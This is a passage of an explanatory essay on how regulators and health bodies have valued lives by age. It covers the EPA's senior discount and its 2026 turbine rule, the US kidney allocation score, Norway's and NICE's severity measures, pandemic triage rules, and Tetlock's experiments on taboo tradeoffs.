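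The clearest exchange on principle began when Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, imagined simultaneous fires at a nursing home and a nursery, and a fire chief with one pump who could save either 11 old people or 10 toddlers. They thought he should obviously save the toddlers. The Center for Effective Government replied that a real town would have enough pumps for both, and that if it didn't, the mayor would soon be out of a job. This is probably right about the politics, but it answers the question only by denying that anyone has to choose. Reason described a choice that regulators could plausibly face between two rules, one mainly protecting children and the other mainly the old, that overlap so much that adopting both would be wasteful.

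Most of the anger can't have been about pricing life as such, though. The protesters wanted the EPA to value everyone equally, as it had before, and its usual method priced every life at $6 million.

The suspicion about motive helps explain why environmental groups joined a campaign about the treatment of the elderly. Air pollution mostly kills old people, so a lower value for their lives makes every air pollution rule look less worthwhile. Lieberman accused the administration of "selling out America's grandparents at a discount for the benefit of polluters". Critics also distrusted Graham, whose Harvard research center had taken money from companies subject to health regulations, including the tobacco company Philip Morris.

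There was some evidence on the other side. The Alternative Estimate made the administration's own bill look worse, and OMB officials told the Los Angeles Times that Graham's approach had helped produce a rule on diesel emissions that environmentalists praised. But Lieberman was mainly worried about later rules, and the method could still defeat a stricter one even if it made little difference to this bill.

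In his memo, Graham conceded the point about evidence and very little else. He removed the most offensive number but left in place the assumptions that had lowered the estimated benefits far more. If the critics mainly worried that low estimates would weaken regulation, they won a small part of what they wanted. The EPA's decision to count only deaths within weeks of exposure lowered the benefits by seven times as much as the number Graham removed, but few people would have protested it.

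### A lower value for everyone

In July 2008 the Associated Press reported that the EPA had quietly lowered its VSL to $6.9 million, almost $1 million less than five years earlier after adjusting for inflation. The agency's air office had cut the value by 8% in 2004, and in May 2008 it had left out a year's inflation adjustment in a rule on pollution from trains and boats. Together, the two changes lowered the value by about 11%.

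The EPA said it had followed the research on what people would pay to reduce risks. The change was small compared with the range of values in that research. According to the Congressional Research Service, Circular A-4 mentions studies with values from $1 million to $10 million and doesn't recommend any particular one. But news stories presented the change as a fall in the worth of an American life, and environmentalists suspected the administration of trying to avoid tougher rules. Senator Barbara Boxer, who chaired the Senate's environment committee, proposed a law to reverse it. Viscusi also objected, arguing that people pay more for safety as they get richer, so the value should have been rising.

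This cut applied equally to people of every age, so critics could no longer complain of discrimination, but they still accused the agency of devaluing lives. That accusation was not new. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, cites a 1985 *Washington Post* headline that a life might be worth less under the Reagan administration than readers had thought.

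The 2008 episode also shows a risk of changing such a number quietly. The EPA did not announce the change, so it missed a chance to explain its reasons, and readers first learned of the change from journalists who had compared several years of the agency's analyses.

### A premium for children

In 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products, proposed a change in the other direction. It would value a child's life at $23.2 million, twice the $11.6 million for an adult's. Kniesner and Viscusi trace the proposal to a safety standard for the cords on custom window blinds, which can strangle small children. The commission relied on reviews of surveys in which parents said what they would pay to protect a child.

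The standard's benefits would have exceeded its costs only if a child's life had counted three times as much as an adult's, so doubling the value wasn't enough. The commission adopted the standard anyway, because its rules don't have to pass a cost-benefit test. A federal appeals court overturned the standard in 2023, but Kniesner and Viscusi don't say the doubled value was the reason.

Their own objection is that the premium makes no sense at age 18, where it ends. After adjusting for inflation, the CPSC's proposal would value a 17-year-old's life at $24.6 million, while an 18-year-old's would be worth $6.1 million based on wage data. People's attitudes to safety don't change by 75% when they turn 18. They also consider the surveys of parents too inconsistent to support any premium.

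These are economists' criticisms, and the proposal doesn't seem to have provoked anything like the protests of 2003. Yet the CPSC's proposal would value an adult's life at 50% of a child's, a steeper reduction than the senior discount, which valued an older person's life at 63% of a younger person's. The commission also speculated that there might be a case for lowering the value for senior citizens.

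The milder response may be partly due to presentation, since the CPSC raised one group's value without lowering anyone else's, and no one could point to a number that had gone down. Another possible reason is that the proposal made a safety rule look better, which gave consumer and health groups no reason to suspect the commission's motives. It may also have mattered that the proposal came from a small agency, in technical guidance prompted by a rule on window blinds. Or people may simply think that children should come first, as most respondents in Cropper's survey favored the young. A single case can't separate these explanations.

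### The EPA stops pricing health benefits

The EPA took a different approach on January 12, 2026, when it released a final rule on nitrogen oxide emissions from new gas turbines, most of them in power plants. When it proposed tighter limits in 2024, it had estimated long-term health benefits of up to $670 million from lower levels of fine particles and ozone. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, reported that the final rule came with no such estimate.

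The agency's stated reason was uncertainty. It wrote that its earlier practice had given the public "a false sense of precision" about the value of cutting these two pollutants, especially now that emissions were much lower. It had published specific estimates without ranges or other qualifications, it said, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. It would stop putting a money value on these benefits until it was confident enough in the modeling, but would continue to estimate what the rules cost businesses.

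The change drew fierce criticism. *The New York Times* ran the headline "Trump's E.P.A. Has Put a Value on Human Life: Zero Dollars". John Walke, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called the change "reckless, dangerous, and illegal". Viscusi, who had helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks more than four decades earlier, also said the EPA was using a value of zero, which he called "unprecedented".

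The EPA rejected this reading. Its spokeswoman, Brigit Hirsch, wrote that not monetizing the impact on health "DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" it. According to Vox journalist Irfan, Lee Zeldin, who headed the agency, said it was still considering lives saved and dismissed the reporting as "fake news".

The law gives this reply some support. Arnold & Porter explain that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to base limits for new turbines on the best technology available at a reasonable cost. The Act doesn't require the agency to weigh that cost against the monetary value of better health. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs at all when it sets the national air quality standards, which define the acceptable level of outdoor pollution. So the agency did not reach its turbine limits by valuing human life at zero, and a rule set that way would have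 been easy to challenge in court.

But the analysis also influences the White House and the public. Presidents since Reagan have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules. If costs appear in dollars and health benefits don't, readers can't compare the two. Christa Hasenkopf, who directs a clean air program at the University of Chicago, made this point to Irfan. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, called the change "convenient to the point of being instrumental" to weakening limits on particles.

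The EPA could also have given Hirsch's reply more substance. An agency that dislikes pricing lives can still publish the number of deaths it expects to prevent. For the turbine rule, the EPA estimated how many tons of nitrogen oxides the rule would keep out of the air, but described the health effects only in words. It also didn't have to remove its estimate of the health benefits to avoid a false sense of precision. It could have shown how the estimate changed under different assumptions, as it did in 2002 with tables for Clear Skies, where the benefits ranged from 41% lower to 179% higher.

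In the summer 2026 issue of Issues in Science and Technology, a member of Colorado's Air Quality Control Commission criticized the omission and argued that the EPA can estimate the benefits of pollution control as transparently as the costs. According to Arnold & Porter, courts don't enforce the presidential orders that require agencies to compare costs and benefits. Opponents who want to challenge a rule in court therefore have to rely on something else, such as the requirements of the Clean Air Act.

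### Two ways to arrive at zero

Critics have accused the EPA of valuing lives at zero both when it stated a lower number and when it declined to state one. In 2003 Carol Browner, a former head of the agency, accused it of "zeroing out the lives of seniors", although it had published a value of $2.3 million for those lives. In 2026 it published no value, and the headline was "Zero Dollars".

Critics objected for similar reasons both times. The change made the case for limiting pollution look weaker, and it came from an administration they already suspected of favoring industry. In 2026 environmental groups were defending pricing lives, which some of their allies had attacked in 2003. Arnold & Porter describe a broader reversal, in which progressives now point to the enormous estimated benefits of clean air rules and conservatives question the calculations. Both sides seem to judge the method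 partly by the rules it supports.

A later case suggests that the direction of the change may matter more than the discount itself. Kniesner and Viscusi found that a steeper senior discount had returned in the EPA's 2023 estimates of the harm from greenhouse gases. The agency multiplied a fixed value per year by the years a person has left, which gives a VSL of $12.6 million at age 40, $4.8 million at 70 and $2.8 million at 80. An 80-year-old's life counts for 78% less than a 40-year-old's, about twice the discount that brought people to the hearings in 2003. But the EPA used these estimates to show the benefits of cutting emissions, and the objections seem to have come mainly from economists. The discount was also hard to spot in a long technical calculation, so many people who might have protested probably never heard of it.

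## Age rules in the rationing of health care

The EPA's senior discount changed the estimated benefits of a pollution rule, whereas health services ration more directly. If a donated kidney goes to a 35-year-old, a 65-year-old on the same waiting list stays on dialysis. Several health bodies have published rules that favored younger patients, then withdrawn them after objections. But the replacement rules usually favor the young too, and some have lasted for years.

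### How the Global Burden of Disease study dropped its age weights

Governments and donors use the Global Burden of Disease study to set priorities, although it compares diseases, not patients. The study originally gave more weight to years lived in young adulthood and discounted future years at 3%. Most of the objectors were academics. Mathers and Stevens (2013) describe in *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011* how the study's leaders consulted 21 philosophers, ethicists and economists in July 2011. The leaders then dropped both the age weights and the discounting, and the World Health Organization (WHO) did the same for its own estimates. IHME, the institute that leads the study, also attributes the change to criticism and this consultation.

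The researchers dropped the age weights because they had changed what the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures. Murray had defended the weights by arguing that years at some ages matter more to society. By 2010 the study's leaders wanted the DALY to measure only lost health, and a year of health is the same amount of health at 25 and at 75. When other researchers proposed giving newborns' deaths less weight, Murray and colleagues replied that such considerations belonged in social priorities, not in the basic measure. People who use the DALY are therefore left to decide whether age should matter.

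Age still matters a great deal in the DALY because the young have more years to lose. Under the original method, a man's death in his late twenties counted for about 12 times as much as one in his early eighties. Under WHO's new method, it counts for about five times as much. Most of the change in older people's share of the years of life lost came from WHO's lesser-known decision to raise its standard life expectancy at birth to 92 years. For deaths in 2011, people aged 70 and over accounted for 11% of the years lost with age weights and discounting, 12% without them, and 16% once the life expectancy was also raised. Dropping the weights and discounting had little effect because the first change raised older people's share and the second lowered it, so they partly canceled out.

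### Matching kidneys to patients

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for distributing organs from dead donors. In the 2000s it gave kidneys mainly to those who had waited longest. American Medical News (2011) reported that the share of kidneys going to people aged 18 to 34 fell from 30% in 1990 to 13% in 2009. Alan Leichtman, a kidney specialist at the University of Michigan, complained that "we are wasting hundreds of thousands of potential years of life." Some old patients died with a kidney that could have worked for decades more, and some young patients needed another transplant after theirs failed.

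The network first considered ranking patients by life years from transplant, the extra years each could expect from a particular kidney compared with staying on dialysis. UNOS's *Proposed kidney allocation concepts* (2008) asked doctors, patients and the public to comment on the idea. According to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012), the network abandoned the idea because it was too complicated. A patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so hospitals wouldn't know whom to keep ready for surgery. The network didn't mention age in its stated reasons.

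The next plan, from February 2011, used age openly. For 80% of kidneys, patients within 15 years of the donor's age would come first. Federal officials warned that this might break the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which covers programs that receive federal money. They saw the 15-year limit as arbitrary because a patient 16 years older than the donor is medically much like one 14 years older. John Friedewald, who chaired the network's kidney committee, told KFF Health News that the Department of Justice had said the plan "could constitute age discrimination and be illegal", but Eidelson (2013), in *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act*, attributes the objection to the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

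The committee then proposed a much smaller change. The 20% of adults with the longest expected survival would come before other adults for the best 20% of kidneys, and waiting time would still largely decide who got the rest. A score estimates survival from age, diabetes, previous transplants and time on dialysis. For an adult of 25 or over who is on dialysis, without diabetes or an earlier transplant, the formula is:

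score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

A lower score means longer expected survival. Before small adjustments, diabetes adds 1.262 to a 25-year-old's score, the same amount as being 27 years older would. A young diabetic can therefore rank below a healthy 40-year-old.

The committee told its critics that the proposal had no hard age cutoffs. Although no age limit was written into the formula, it had one in practice. Friedewald (2013), in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*, showed the network's board that the top group included 97% of candidates aged 18 to 25, 10% of those aged 46 to 55 and nobody older.

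Friedewald also compared the new proposal with the earlier ones:

| Design | Extra life-years gained per year | Share of transplants to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Life years from transplant, with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| Life years from transplant | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and survival score | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Survival score for the best 20% of kidneys | 8,380 | 52% |

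People over 50 made up 63% of the waiting list but would get less than that share under every design. The last design disadvantaged them the least, but it would have gained only about a quarter as many life-years as the most aggressive one.

Patients noticed that the proposal still used age. OPTN/UNOS's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) counts 225 public comments, with 121 in favor of the proposal and 96 against. Of those against, 43 raised older patients' access to kidneys. Some were made on behalf of people with polycystic kidney disease, who usually lose their kidneys in their fifties but are often otherwise healthy. The committee kept the score unchanged. In *New UNOS Standards for Kidney Allocation* (Myers, 2014), written as the rules were about to take effect in December 2014, a patient described how his surgeon drew four boxes for donors of different ages and crossed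 out the youngest. The network was still using the score a decade later.

The law helps explain why the score survived. According to HHS's *Age Discrimination*, the Act allows a program to consider age when its normal operation reasonably requires it. Officials accepted age in the score because it stood in for conditions such as heart disease, which the network's database didn't record. Eidelson finds this distinction weak because under either rule, age is used to estimate how long someone will live, and a patient can miss out on a better kidney for being a year too old. He suspects that officials were more deferential because the score put age next to diabetes and made the choice look medical. He also offers the kinder explanation that a rule which doesn't openly sort people by age is less likely to convey that the old are worth less.

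When HHS explained the Act's rules in 1979, it said, as an example, that a medical school could not reject applicants aged 35 and over because they would practice for fewer years, even if age reasonably predicted career length. The same reasoning could count against the kidney score. Eidelson answers that federal rules require the transplant network to make the best use of organs, so gaining more years is part of its purpose in a way that long careers are not part of a medical school's.

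### Norway stops counting from birth

*A new proposal for priority setting in Norway* sets out three criteria that a Norwegian government committee proposed in 2014 for setting priorities in health care. A treatment would get higher priority the more health it produced, the fewer resources it used, and the more healthy years its patients would otherwise lose over their whole lives. The last criterion was close to the fair innings argument because it counted from birth. *Are all QALYs equal* (Olsen, 2019) distinguishes this lifetime loss from absolute shortfall, which counts only the healthy years a patient stands to lose from now on.

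The difference is large for the patients in Plans A and B. Suppose a full life is 80 healthy years and every patient has been healthy so far. A 30-year-old who dies loses 50 years by either measure. An 80-year-old who dies has no shortfall over a lifetime, but an absolute shortfall of eight years.

In the public consultation, many respondents feared that the lifetime criterion would disadvantage older patients. The government appointed a working group under the health economist Jon Magnussen. The group recommended absolute shortfall instead, which parliament endorsed in 2016. It argued that the health service's main task was to treat disease, "not to compensate for previous health losses", according to the Norwegian government's *The Magnussen report on severity*. Unlike the lifetime criterion, absolute shortfall gives a 50-year-old who has been ill since childhood no priority over one who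 fell ill last month and has the same outlook.

The full report, the Norwegian government's *På ramme alvor*, acknowledges that absolute shortfall will often be largest for diseases of the young. The group denied that this gave older patients lower priority and promised they would still get the care they needed. Those assurances are hard to accept when money is short. If two drugs have the same cost and benefit but the budget covers only one, the criterion favors the one for younger patients. Older patients did better than under the 2014 proposal but did not get equal priority.

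### Britain rejects a measure and then brings it back

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which drugs England's health service should pay for, mainly by comparing their cost with the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they add. The government also asked it to consider "wider societal benefit". PharmaTimes' *NICE rejects “wider societal benefit” test for new drugs* (2014) describes this as a treatment's effect on how much patients produce or consume. On that measure, curing a worker would usually score higher than curing a pensioner.

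*NICE responds to Telegraph article on value based assessment* (Wonder, 2015) reproduces a statement NICE issued in January 2014 after an article in the *Telegraph*. Carole Longson, a NICE director, said it would be "wrong morally and legally" to treat an older patient as less valuable to society. Later that month, NICE refused to adopt a proposed "benefit" test. According to its board's notes, quoted in Pharmafile's *NICE rejects ‘benefit’ test* (2014), "our age has an impact on what we are able to contribute", however broadly the benefit is defined.

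NICE's alternative was "wider societal impact", meaning how far a disease stops someone from taking part in society. But PMLive reported that NICE planned to measure this by absolute shortfall, which also tends to favor the young. An MP on the House of Commons Health Committee raised the earlier controversy when NICE gave evidence about the new plan. The consultation produced no agreement, and NICE did not adopt the measure.

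In 2022 NICE adopted absolute shortfall after all, this time as a measure of severity. It now gives QALYs extra weight when patients would otherwise lose a large number of QALYs or a large proportion of those they had left:

| QALYs lost to the disease | Proportion of remaining QALYs lost | Weight on each QALY gained |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Under 85% | 1 |
| 12 to under 18 | 85% to under 95% | 1.2 |
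| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

Patients get the higher of two weights, one based on the number of QALYs they lose and the other on the proportion. Suppose a 30-year-old could expect 20 QALYs after discounting and an 80-year-old could expect 5, and each has a disease that will destroy 92% of those QALYs. The 30-year-old loses 18.4 QALYs, which gives a weight of 1.7. The 80-year-old loses 4.6, too few for extra weight, but gets a weight of 1.2 because of the proportion lost.

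The measure that NICE dropped when it was used to represent people's place in society has lasted as a measure of how ill they are. The comparison isn't perfect, because the 2022 rule also gives old people a second way to qualify. But it suggests that the reason an agency gives for a calculation can matter as much as the calculation.

### Ventilators in the pandemic

On March 6, 2020, as intensive care units in northern Italy filled up, the Italian society of intensive care doctors published recommendations for choosing between patients. The society said that hospitals might eventually have to set an age limit for admission, to save those with the best chance of survival and the most years ahead. The head of the national federation of doctors' associations responded that the profession's code of ethics remained its guide. In January 2021 the society issued new guidance with Italy's forensic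 doctors, telling hospitals to consider age only as part of an overall assessment of the patient, and never as a cutoff. This was much the same change that the American kidney committee made when it replaced an age cutoff with an assessment that includes age.

In the United States, disability groups filed complaints with HHS against several states' emergency plans. Alabama's 2010 plan let hospitals deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities, and officials were also concerned that it mentioned age as a possible ground for exclusion. Alabama withdrew those parts in April 2020. Utah later agreed to stop considering patients' long-term life expectancy when deciding who got treatment. Hospitals could still consider whether a patient was likely to survive the immediate illness. Older COVID-19 patients were more likely to die, so age could still affect the decision, but it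 no longer counted against an old person who would recover. Everyone in Plans A and B would survive with treatment, so a rule based on short-term survival gives no reason to put the three 30-year-olds first.

Germany wrote a similar rule into law. In December 2021 its Constitutional Court held that the state had failed to protect disabled people from discrimination in triage, and told parliament to act. The 2022 law allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival. It required them to disregard age, disability, frailty and longer-term life expectancy unless these affected that chance, and it forbade them to take a ventilator from one patient to give to another.

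Doctors, including two emergency and intensive care doctors from Bremerhaven, challenged the law, and the court struck it down in a decision published on November 4, 2025. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) explains that the law violated health workers' freedom to practice their occupation because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. experten's *Verfassungsgericht erklärt § 5c IfSG für nichtig* reports a vote of six to two and says that only the individual states can now make such rules. The ruling therefore did not establish that doctors may use age, or that a ban on using it is wrong. The federal and state disability commissioners make this point in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) and urge the states to agree on uniform protections.

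The reactions to the ruling show that a rule can meet opposition even when it forbids ranking people by age. In *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), the Ärztekammer Bremen, the city's medical association, welcomed the ruling as a defense of doctors' freedom to choose treatments. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the Hesse medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, declared that no law could regulate triage because each case needs its own judgment. Disability groups wanted a written rule because they didn't trust that judgment. In *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025), the Deutscher Behindertenrat, the German disability council, worried that patients' protection in an emergency would now depend on where they lived.

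### American limits on the QALY

American law also restricts the QALY. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 stops Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and some disabled people, from using a limit on cost per QALY to decide what it covers. When Congress let Medicare negotiate drug prices in 2022, it barred the program from using research in ways that value extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life less than extending someone else's. A 2024 HHS rule prohibits organizations that HHS funds from limiting access to care by using a measure that values longer life less because of disability.

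Some members of Congress want a broader ban. A bill to keep QALYs and "similar measures" out of all federal health programs passed the House along party lines in February 2024 but did not become law. Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House But Its Vague Ban Against 'Similar Measures'* reported that a leading Democrat called it a "Trojan horse" meant to undermine cuts in drug prices. Opponents of the EPA's discount also questioned the motive behind it.

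Supporters introduced a new version in June 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025). According to a summary by the advocacy group PIPC, *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act* (2025), the bill would extend the existing Medicare limits to other programs, including Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*.

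It is unclear how much a ban like this would cover. LegisTrack's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* says the bill would stop agencies from valuing the extension of an elderly person's life less than that of a younger person's. If that only means one extra year must count equally at every age, an agency could still favor the young by counting years. If it means saving an 80-year-old must count as much as saving a 30-year-old, counting years would also be illegal. American policy is much stricter about the use of age in drug pricing than in kidney allocation, where HHS oversees a transplant network whose score kept everyone over 55 out of the top group in 2013.

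### Why some age rules lasted

In most of these cases, the withdrawn rule gave way to one under which age still matters:

| Withdrawn rule | Main objection | What replaced it | How age still matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age weights in the DALY | Academics: a health measure shouldn't include social value | Equal weight for every year | The young have more years to lose |
| Kidney matching within 15 years | Federal officials: an arbitrary use of age | Survival score for the best kidneys | Age is part of the score |
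| Norway's lifetime health loss | Consultation respondents: unfair to older patients | Absolute shortfall | The young have more future health to lose |
| Britain's wider societal benefit | NICE: would disadvantage older patients | Severity weighting, eight years later | Absolute shortfall can raise the weight |
| Italy's possible age limit | Doctors: conflicts with medical ethics | Overall assessment of the patient | Age is part of the assessment |
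| Utah's use of long-term life expectancy | Disability groups: discriminatory | Short-term survival | Older patients are often less likely to survive |

Combining age with other factors seems to have helped in the kidney and Italian cases, but it can't be the whole explanation. The DALY already combined age with severity and years lost when critics attacked its weights. Norway's lifetime criterion and the absolute shortfall criterion that replaced it were each one of three criteria.

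An explanation based on how the rules were justified fits more of the cases. The rules that failed often depended on people's contribution to society, how long they had already lived, or age itself. Those that lasted depend on a patient's illness or the predicted result of treatment, and they consider age because it affects both. An older patient may lose out under either kind of rule, but is less likely to feel insulted by one based on prognosis. Eidelson draws the same connection with the EPA's discount, which people took to mean that the old were worth less, whatever the agency intended.

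However, most of the replacement rules also disadvantaged older people less. Under the kidney score, people over 50 were projected to receive 52% of transplants, compared with 45% under age matching alone. Norway's new criterion counted eight lost years for an 80-year-old instead of none. These rules may have lasted for that reason, so it is unclear from these cases how much the new justification helped.

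A less likely explanation is that the replacements survived only because nobody noticed them. Dozens of people complained about the kidney score before the network adopted it, and Norway's working group discussed the effect of age in its report. But the commenters were mostly patients, doctors and their organizations, and the wider public may never have learned that the score included age.

Some openly age-based rules have lasted too. The same American system that gave up age matching has long given children priority for good kidneys, with a firm cutoff at 18. Since 1999, the European organ-sharing network Eurotransplant has run a senior program that offers kidneys from donors aged 65 and over to recipients in the same age group. A Eurotransplant newsletter (2012) describes a version of the program that matches tissue type as well as age. Older patients get older kidneys but usually wait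 less. These cases show that an agency can keep an openly age-based rule, at least when it helps children or gives older patients a benefit they can see.

### The cases that never became famous

We can't estimate from these cases how often open age rules fail. People write about a rule when it causes an uproar, so failures are overrepresented among well-known cases. If 100 agencies published age rules and five had to back down, most of the literature would be about those five, and open rules would seem to usually fail even though 95 had survived. Most of the lasting rules described here also drew attention because they replaced one that had failed.

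Many age rules attract little notice. England's health service invites women for routine breast screening from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday, and publishes both limits. In late 2020 Britain offered COVID-19 vaccines largely in order of age, with the oldest near the front. The policy explicitly ranked people by age in a choice about who would survive, and most people accepted it. Because it favored the old and everyone else could expect a dose within months, it is weak evidence of how people would react to a senior discount. Any estimate of how often openness fails would still have to include rules like these.

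A fairer test would start with every rule of one kind, such as all the triage plans that American states published before 2020, and count how many drew complaints and how many changed. It would also have to follow the rules for many years. Alabama's plan was public for ten years before anyone forced the state to withdraw part of it, so a study that ended before the pandemic would have counted it as a rule that lasted.

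## Experiments on why explicit tradeoffs anger people

It is hard to tell from the history of real rules exactly what people objected to, because the rules differ in too many ways. The senior discount put a price on life, valued old people's lives less than young people's, and came from an administration its critics distrusted. In an experiment, researchers can change one of these features and hold the rest constant. The best-known experiments suggest that people resent officials for merely considering trading life for money, even if the officials end up choosing life.

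### Why some comparisons offend

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so nobody may weigh it against ordinary goods. Life, love and justice are common examples. The definition covers what people profess, and their choices may not match. For example, someone who calls life priceless may still buy a cheaper car with fewer airbags.

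Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why people refuse such comparisons, since shoppers compare very different things all the time without shame. Fiske and Tetlock (1997) argue in *Taboo Trade-offs* that a deeper reason is constitutive incommensurability, which means that comparing two values can itself undermine one of them. They take an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought it impoverishing to compare the value of a marriage with a rise in salary. Similarly, a man who works out how much money would make up for losing a friend has already shown that he is a poor friend, even if he turns the money down.

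To explain which comparisons have this effect, they use Fiske's theory that people organize their relationships in four basic ways:

- **Communal sharing:** members of a group share something without keeping count, as families do with food.
- **Authority ranking:** people defer to those above them, as soldiers do to officers.
- **Equality matching:** everyone gets the same or takes turns, as in one person, one vote.
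- **Market pricing:** people compare things by ratios, such as prices or benefits per dollar.

A tradeoff becomes taboo when someone applies market pricing to a relationship that people think should be governed by communal duty, authority or equality. Selling a baby violates the communal duty to care for children, paying a substitute to do one's military service violates the state's authority, and buying votes violates equality between citizens. Mistakes in the other direction cause less offense, and someone who gives away what he could have sold may even seem nice.

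Each culture decides which relationship governs which things, and these decisions change over time. Feudal lords considered their land too sacred to sell until some of them ran short of money and sold it to capitalists. During the Civil War, Americans could pay someone to take their place in the army, but by the First World War this was no longer acceptable.

In 1997, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca approached the same behavior through decision theory and called these values "protected". People will trade most goods for one another at some rate, but no amount of anything else makes up for losing a protected value. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* uses human embryos as an example and points out that such a value breaks a cost-benefit analysis, since one side of the calculation becomes infinite. Baron and Spranca traced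 protected values to rules about what a person may do, rather than about the results. A rule that forbids an official to sell a life doesn't help the agent choose between Plan A and Plan B, where people die either way.

### The hospital director

In Tetlock and colleagues' second experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a health care director at a major hospital, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In the taboo version, Robert can save Johnny for $1 million or spend the money on other things, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, Robert must choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy because there is only one liver.

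Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he found it very difficult and made it only after much thought. The researchers also varied whether he saved Johnny, which made eight versions of the story in all, with an average of 28 or 29 readers each. Participants rated the decision on 7-point scales, and the researchers combined ratings such as "immoral", "unfair" and "disgusted" into an outrage score.

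| | Outrage after an easy, quick decision | Outrage after a hard, slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo version (Johnny or $1 million) | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Tragic version (Johnny or another boy) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Long thought made Robert look worse when he was weighing a child against money, and better when he was weighing one child against another.

In the tragic version, participants' outrage hardly depended on which boy Robert saved. In the taboo version, outrage averaged 2.45 if he saved Johnny and 5.41 if he kept the money for the hospital. Saving Johnny quickly drew the lowest score in the whole experiment, 1.51, while saving him after long thought drew about 3.4. Hesitation added almost two points of outrage when Robert saved Johnny, which participants approved of, but only about half a point when he kept the money, which they disapproved of.

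Participants were less eager to punish Robert than to condemn him. Their support for firing him, punishing him or ending a friendship with him averaged 3.01 in the taboo version and 2.67 in the tragic one, both on the lenient side of the scale's midpoint.

The researchers also asked whether participants would volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation. Those who had read the taboo version were more willing (4.88 versus 4.06), especially if Robert had found the decision hard. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, an attempt to reaffirm a value after seeing someone treat it as negotiable. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the story convinced people that hospitals need more help treating desperately ill patients.

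Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, studied the same kinds of tradeoff from the decision-maker's side. In their first experiment, 84 students at the University of Zurich made three choices each. In one taboo choice, a village that had suffered a severe flood could pay for either better flood protection or renovating its square. On a 7-point scale, students rated taboo choices as less difficult (2.34) than an ordinary choice between job offers (2.89) and far less difficult than tragic choices (5.25). A second experiment with 130 students found the same order. Taboo choices also felt slightly more unpleasant than ordinary ones, though in the second experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

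This helps explain why people held Robert's hesitation against him. If most people find it easy to choose a child over money, a man who finds it hard seems to lack something they have. But they find it hard to choose between two children, so a man who chooses quickly seems not to care.

### Written analysis as a record of deliberation

A cost-benefit analysis describes both options, puts figures on them, and can run to hundreds of pages, so readers can tell that the agency deliberated and didn't find the answer obvious. If the public reacts as the participants did, the agency will lose some goodwill by publishing the analysis, even when the analysis leads it to protect people. The EPA was in roughly this position in 2003, when people protested how it had counted deaths in its case for cleaner air.

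The tragic version suggests that an agency choosing between patients should benefit from explaining its reasoning. A hospital that explains at length why one group will get a scarce drug before another may seem to take both groups seriously, while one that states a short rule without reasons may seem callous.

Both inferences go somewhat beyond what the experiment showed. The story changed the speed and difficulty of the decision together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Participants also learned only that Robert had thought for a long time. They didn't read his reasoning, which might have persuaded some and offended others.

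Even before this experiment, Fiske and Tetlock had concluded that honest reasoning that makes a taboo tradeoff plain is probably the least effective strategy for an official who wants to avoid trouble. Officials have to make these tradeoffs because resources are scarce, and they try to escape blame by obscuring the tradeoff, delaying it or passing it to someone else. Fiske and Tetlock meant this as a description of political incentives. It fits the EPA's unannounced cut to its VSL before 2008, but it leaves out the consequences of being caught.

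### Political differences

For their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994. The researchers could clearly classify 90 of them: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 Marxist socialists and 12 libertarians. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food, a house or a lawyer's services, and nine that were illegal or contested, including votes, body parts, adoption rights and someone to serve one's prison sentence.

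Average outrage was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the others. The libertarians, however, were barely annoyed by any of them. Socialists disliked even the ordinary purchases more than other students did. Liberals objected more than conservatives to paying for doctors and lawyers.

The students also rated how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. On a 7-point scale, libertarians averaged 2.10 and every other group about 5. Liberals and conservatives were roughly a point more willing if they answered just after reading the list of taboo purchases than if they answered before reading it.

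The experiment included only 12 libertarians, and the researchers had sought out people with strong views, so it is weak evidence about libertarians in general. It does suggest that hearing a price put on a body part doesn't automatically anger people, and that their reaction depends on what they already believe markets are for.

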